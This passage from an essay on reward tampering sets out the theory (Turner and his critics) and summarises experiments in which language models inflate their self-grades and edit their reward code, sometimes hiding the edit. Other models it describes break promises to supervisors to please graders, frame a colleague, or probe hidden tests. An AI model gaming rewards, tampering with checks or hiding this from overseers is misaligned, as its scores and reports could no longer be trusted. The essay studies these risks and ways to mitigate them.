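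Simulation lets an overseer see an action's likely outcome before anything happens in the real world, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can give the agent much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. This happens if the overseer lets the agent finish the task in a perfect simulator and approves whatever turns out well. With an imperfect simulator, the agent at least has no incentive to exploit anything the simulator leaves out.

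The shopping simulation avoided this difficulty because it could check a television's resolution without relying on anything the chatbot said. Such a check is harder when the agent's own work produces the outcome, as in programming. The chess coach could play each proposed move forward on a separate board and rate the result, which would catch moves that only look good. But if this simulation included the faulty interface, the agent could rig the rating form there too.

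## Do trained AI systems behave this way?

The chess agent works out the value of every plan and picks the best one. Developers rarely build AI systems that way. They usually start with a neural network, let it act, and use reward to adjust its weights. A trained system may therefore not contain a separate utility function that it could rewrite.

Parts of the tampering argument still apply to trained AI systems. A model that writes code can often edit the tests for that code, which gives it some access to whatever produces its score. It can also get the maximum score by rigging those tests.

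It is less clear that a trained system predicts how tampering would change its later scores and chooses actions by those scores, as the argument requires. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each reward does come from whichever reward function is in place when the reward is given. But the training algorithm computes the reward, while the policy chooses the action, and training on reward might not produce a policy that makes such predictions and chooses by them.

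### Turner's objection

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training usually won't produce a reward optimiser, which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. His argument covers policy-gradient methods, which use reward to make the actions that led to it more likely.

In one of his examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's decisions at that moment presumably depend on things like where the trash is, so the reward strengthens those ways of deciding. Suppose the robot later becomes clever enough to understand the button and considers pressing it. Pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to do so, but nothing in its training has made that a reason to press it.

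The robot may even have a reason not to press the button. If it has come to care about trash being in cans, it can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, and that the trash would then stay on the floor. The realistic agent reasons the same way when it refuses to install "return 1". So Turner in effect predicts that a capable trained agent will judge such changes by its current values, whatever rule the training algorithm uses.

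Some textbook theorems seem to contradict Turner, because they guarantee that a learning algorithm will end up with the policy that earns the most reward. He replies that these theorems assume much more thorough exploration than any real agent could survive. If they applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out a highly rewarding drug on the other side of the world, including people who had never tried it.

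Another objection is that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours seeking reward, reaching goals and approaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic success, but most people don't aim for it.

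Turner allows that trained agents may care about reward to some extent, as some people do. He also says he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model already trained on a large body of text. This gap is important because that text probably covered rewards, graders and test suites, so the model may know about them before it receives any reward. If the model sometimes reasons about what a grader will score highly, and that reasoning raises its score, reward can strengthen the reasoning through the process Turner describes.

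### How far reward and the task come apart

Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task. In his view, training should therefore favour the reward-seeking policy over time.

Steve Byrnes, another commenter, replied that the order of events matters. Reward and task completion may go together in the first examples an agent sees, and the agent may come to want either or both. If it comes to want task completion and then becomes capable enough to understand its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

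Lukas Finnveden thought this plausible if reward and task performance differed only in rare cases, such as when an AI seizes control of its reward. He thought it less plausible if they always differ a little. For example, an agent that people rate might nearly always do slightly better by working out what will please the raters. If the chess agent earned an average rating of 0.60 by playing to win and 0.62 by playing to impress its coach, training would keep pushing it towards impressing the coach. Byrnes answered that other features of training might outweigh such a small difference, such as by favouring some kinds of policy over others.

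In their replies, Christiano and Finnveden make a good case that training can produce reward-seeking, but they don't establish that it can produce an agent that rewrites its utility function. If a policy never gets the chance to tamper during training, it receives no extra reward for being willing to, so its behaviour when it does get the chance depends on how its training generalises.

### Planning to tamper and stumbling on it

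A policy can also learn to tamper without foresight. Suppose a policy-gradient method trains the chess agent, which types a random string once every thousand turns. One of these strings happens to be the command that installs "return 1". The agent then receives a reward of 1, above its average of 0.6, so the algorithm makes the command more likely.

What happens next depends on whether anyone resets the reward function. If the developers restore it before every game, the command is rewarded each time, and the agent may eventually learn to start each game with it. If "return 1" stays in place, every later move also gets a reward of 1. Because all moves are then rewarded equally, the rewards on average no longer shift the policy in any particular direction, and the agent keeps playing chess about as well as before.

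The planner in Theorem 14, by contrast, types the command on its first turn, without ever having tried it, because it has worked out what the command will do. After typing it, the planner has no reason to play good chess.

Hiding the command during training would prevent the accidental discovery but wouldn't stop a planner that found the command later from using it. Turner accepts that an AI that presses its reward button while exploring will become more likely to press it again. He recommends keeping the button away from the AI until the AI can understand how pressing it would affect the AI itself.

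We therefore can't tell how an agent came to tamper just from seeing it do so. The standard agents in REALab tampered in most episodes, but they had many chances to learn by trial and error that tampering raised their reward.

### When a model grades itself

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave language models direct control over their reward. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

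They compared three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward, not from self-grading itself.

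On the summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 in the Selfgrade condition, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation by subtracting average accuracy from the average grade. For summaries, grade inflation reached about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition, but it was already about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where a high grade earned nothing. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition and close to zero or negative in the Honest condition.

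The models inflated their grades more when the grades set the reward, especially where quality was hard to judge. But much of the inflation on summaries was overconfidence unrelated to reward. Since the measure subtracts accuracy, some of the remaining difference may also come from worse summaries.

Africa and Ting prove a lemma that resembles Theorem 14. If an action that manipulates the score always earns 1, and honest work earns at most r per step, an agent gives up at least 1 − r by choosing honest work now. For the chess agent, r is 0.6, so it gives up at least 0.4.

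But the lemma concerns a different kind of tampering. In the Selfgrade condition, the reward function stays the same and returns the grade it receives. The model controls that function's input, as the chess agent does when it reprograms the chess program. Before-action and after-action evaluation agree here, so we can't tell from the experiment which rule the models follow.

The models didn't need to plan to inflate their grades, either. Whenever a model happened to give itself a higher grade, it received a higher reward, so training made high grades more likely. The Selfgrade condition didn't reward good summaries, so Llama's low accuracy isn't evidence that it gave up on summarising in order to cheat. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

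Africa and Ting recommend separating evaluation from reward, but warn that this may not be enough for more capable models. A model that understood how people used its grades might inflate them to influence a decision about its deployment, even if the grades had no effect on its reward.

### Generalising from flattery to tampering

*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models would tamper with their reward without being directly trained to do so. The researchers trained a language model in a series of settings that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with flattering a user's political views and later altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. In the last setting, which they kept out of training, the model could edit a copy of its own code to increase its reward.

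The trained model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those trials, it also tried to hide what it had done. A model that had not been trained in any of these settings never tampered in 100,000 trials.

The model never trained in the last setting, so it can't have learned to tamper there. The tampering must have generalised from the earlier kinds of cheating. But an agent that chose whatever the edited reward function would score highest would have made the edit almost every time. One edit in 730 trials is too few to suggest that the model usually chose this way.

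Training the model not to flatter users greatly reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. Adding standard training for harmlessness made no significant difference. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was artificial, because the researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and given it a hidden scratchpad for making plans. They made no claim about how the models of the time would behave in realistic situations.

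*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* examined 19 studies of AI systems released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. The review found that two studies had consistent results, but that the rates were low and nobody had confirmed that the behaviour arises under natural conditions.

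### Cheating that spreads

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's own training environments. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the main result was that these models then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Anthropic's models and training environments aren't public, so Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with four openly available models.

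The researchers introduced the models to three ways to cheat. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In the other, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the cheats. In both versions, the models then trained on programming problems where cheating would work.

All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described how. After training on the documents alone, only the two Olmo models did. Misbehaviour in other settings was inconsistent. The Olmo models trained on the documents had average rates of misaligned behaviour from 5.7% to 12.8%, mostly because of a single test in which they framed a colleague in 15% to 65% of cases.

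Some of this may not have come from rewarding the cheats. Golechha and colleagues found that in two of the four models, training on the documents raised the rate of misaligned behaviour before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect.

Neither study closely tests the tampering argument, because the researchers taught the models how to cheat instead of letting them work it out. The spread of misbehaviour also isn't what one would expect of an agent that cares only about reward, since framing a colleague in a separate test earned the models nothing. It fits at least as well with Turner's view that reward shapes a policy's habits and values, with effects that may go beyond the rewarded task.

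A further result suggests that some of the cheating was habit. In several training runs, Golechha and colleagues saw a model try to solve the problem properly in its written reasoning and then cheat anyway, which they suspect reflects memorisation. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what determines its answer, so the model may have planned to cheat without writing it down.

### Do models care what the grader wants?

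A better test is to change what a model believes about its reward and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output.

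Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well, because the model may suspect a test. The researchers instead trained it on invented articles, memos and transcripts. To measure its preference between two equivalent ways of writing a loop in code, they:

1. trained one copy on documents in which the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B;
2. trained another copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round;
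3. gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used style A.

gap = (rate of A when the grader prefers A) − (rate of A when the grader prefers B)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents had to describe both the grader's and the users' preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's might treat them as the users' too.

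Højmark and colleagues also used the method on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The figures below are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Point in o3's training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
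| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On a set of 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its preferences between users and developers changed much less. These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model care more about what its grader wants, as Christiano expected. They also count against a broad reading of Turner's claim, though he had excluded models that already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins.

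Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 without safety training, mostly on coding tasks, and say their conclusions apply only to the kinds of task they tested. Their measure also can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

More importantly for the tampering argument, the grader in these tests keeps the same preferences whatever the model does. A model that breaks a promise to please such a grader would do so under either evaluation rule. The documents would distinguish the rules only if they described an action that replaces the grader with one that approves of everything. A model that wanted the approval of whichever grader was in place afterwards would have a reason to take that action, but a model that judged by the present grader's standards would not.

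Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests without ever thinking about its reward. A reward-seeker, meanwhile, may behave well because it believes good behaviour earns reward. But the two often occur together. When researchers at Redwood Research trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack its rewards, the model's gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points.

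More recent models also show signs of attending to how they are scored. In one evaluation that Højmark and colleagues cite, an OpenAI model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. They also report that Anthropic detected internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

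### Judging an experience before learning from it

If training can push an agent towards tampering, one remedy is to check each experience before the agent learns from it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a method that does this, and describes it as a practical form of current-reward-function optimisation. The method treats learning from each experience as a proposed self-modification, which the agent judges by its current values. Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, did not count ordinary learning as self-modification.

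The agent keeps a store of past experiences to learn from. It also has a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come. A new experience consists of a state, an action, the reward received and the state that followed. The agent then:

1. compares the reward it received with the reward model's prediction, and accepts the experience without further checks if the two are close;
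2. otherwise makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it;
3. runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with its present reward model and value function, which it holds fixed during the comparison;
4. keeps the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other, and discards it if not.

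The score for each run is

score = (predicted rewards for the next n steps, discounted) + γⁿ × (estimated value from there on)

Suppose the chess agent types its command by accident and receives 1. The copy that learns from this will type the command again and go on to play badly, which is worth 1.5 by the original function. The copy that doesn't learn from it will play honestly, which is worth 6. If the agent's estimates are reasonably accurate, the agent discards the experience.

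Opryshko and colleagues prove how accurate the estimates need to be. If every score is within ε of the true total, the agent can misjudge the difference between the two copies by at most 2ε, which happens when it overrates one by ε and underrates the other by ε. It will therefore reject any experience that would lower the true total by more than 2ε, and never reject one that would raise it by more than 2ε. In the chess example, the true loss is 4.5, so the agent is certain to reject the experience if ε is below 2.25.

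Small errors in the reward model can add up, however. With the grid-world settings (a discount factor of 0.95 and runs of 30 steps), ε can be as large as 15.7 times the reward model's worst error plus 0.21 times the value function's worst error. A reward model off by 0.1 could then put the score off by about 1.6. The researchers expect the errors to partly cancel, because the same estimator scores both copies. The guarantee also covers only one experience at a time, so it doesn't limit the total harm from accepting many slightly bad ones.

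### Seven tests and a simpler rival

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds and three simulations of moving robots, with ten training runs in each. The ordinary learning algorithms exploited the flaws in their rewards. The agents that checked their experiences ended up performing about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the true reward.

The researchers also tried a simpler method. They froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from every experience, using the frozen model's predictions in place of the rewards the agent received.

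| Environment | How the agent can get false reward | Result with a frozen reward model and no check |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Press a cell that pays +5 but leads the agent to move the box the wrong way | As good as training on the true reward |
| Absent Supervisor | Take a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor is there to punish it | Much worse |
| Tomato Watering | Step into a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato | Worse, but not a fair comparison |
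| Rocks and Diamonds | Flip a switch that makes rocks pay +10 | As good as training on the true reward |
| Reacher, a robot arm | Hold the arm in one small region for 15 steps to get +50 | As good as training on the true reward |
| Ant, a legged robot | Hit the ground hard at speed, which inflates the reward | As good as training on the true reward |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | Run with the front of the body too low, which also inflates the reward | As good as training on the true reward |

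The frozen reward model did as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven environments. This supports judging by present values, because freezing the reward model is one of the simplest ways to do it. But much of the success may therefore not depend on the forecasts. The check clearly helped in Absent Supervisor, where the agent learned to exploit errors in the frozen model.

Tomato Watering is a different kind of exception. The checking method worked there only because the researchers gave the agent a world model that tracked which tomatoes were really watered. The bucket falsifies the agent's observations, so this is input tampering, and judging by present values isn't enough to prevent it. Like Hibbard's agent, this one needed to score the state of the world and not just its observations.

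Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the agent just before and just after a single small learning step, without forecasting further. This didn't reliably prevent the hacking, because the agent's behaviour changed only after its value function had begun to favour the hack. By then, the standard it used to judge the change had already shifted.

Forecasting made training take 1.8 times as long as usual for Reacher, 3.0 times for Ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah. The agents were small neural networks, and the main tests used known rules of the environment to score the two copies. A learned model of the environment worked just as well in an extra test in Box Moving, but the researchers didn't try this in the other six environments. These experiments don't show whether the method would work for a large language model, or for an agent that has to learn how a more complicated world behaves.

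The method also needs some initial experience that contains no hacking. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected it in versions that gave the agent no opportunity to hack. For the robots, random movements were enough, since they were very unlikely to trigger the false rewards. In Box Moving, 300 steps of initial training were enough for every run to avoid the hack, but without any, the agent hacked as much as an ordinary learner.

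If the agent's current values are wrong, the check will preserve them. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the boat race in CoastRunners, where an agent whose reward model has learned to reward hitting targets would see nothing wrong with circling to hit more of them. If a designer later corrected the reward, the agent might reject the experiences that reflected the correction, because the copy trained on them would score worse by the agent's old standard.
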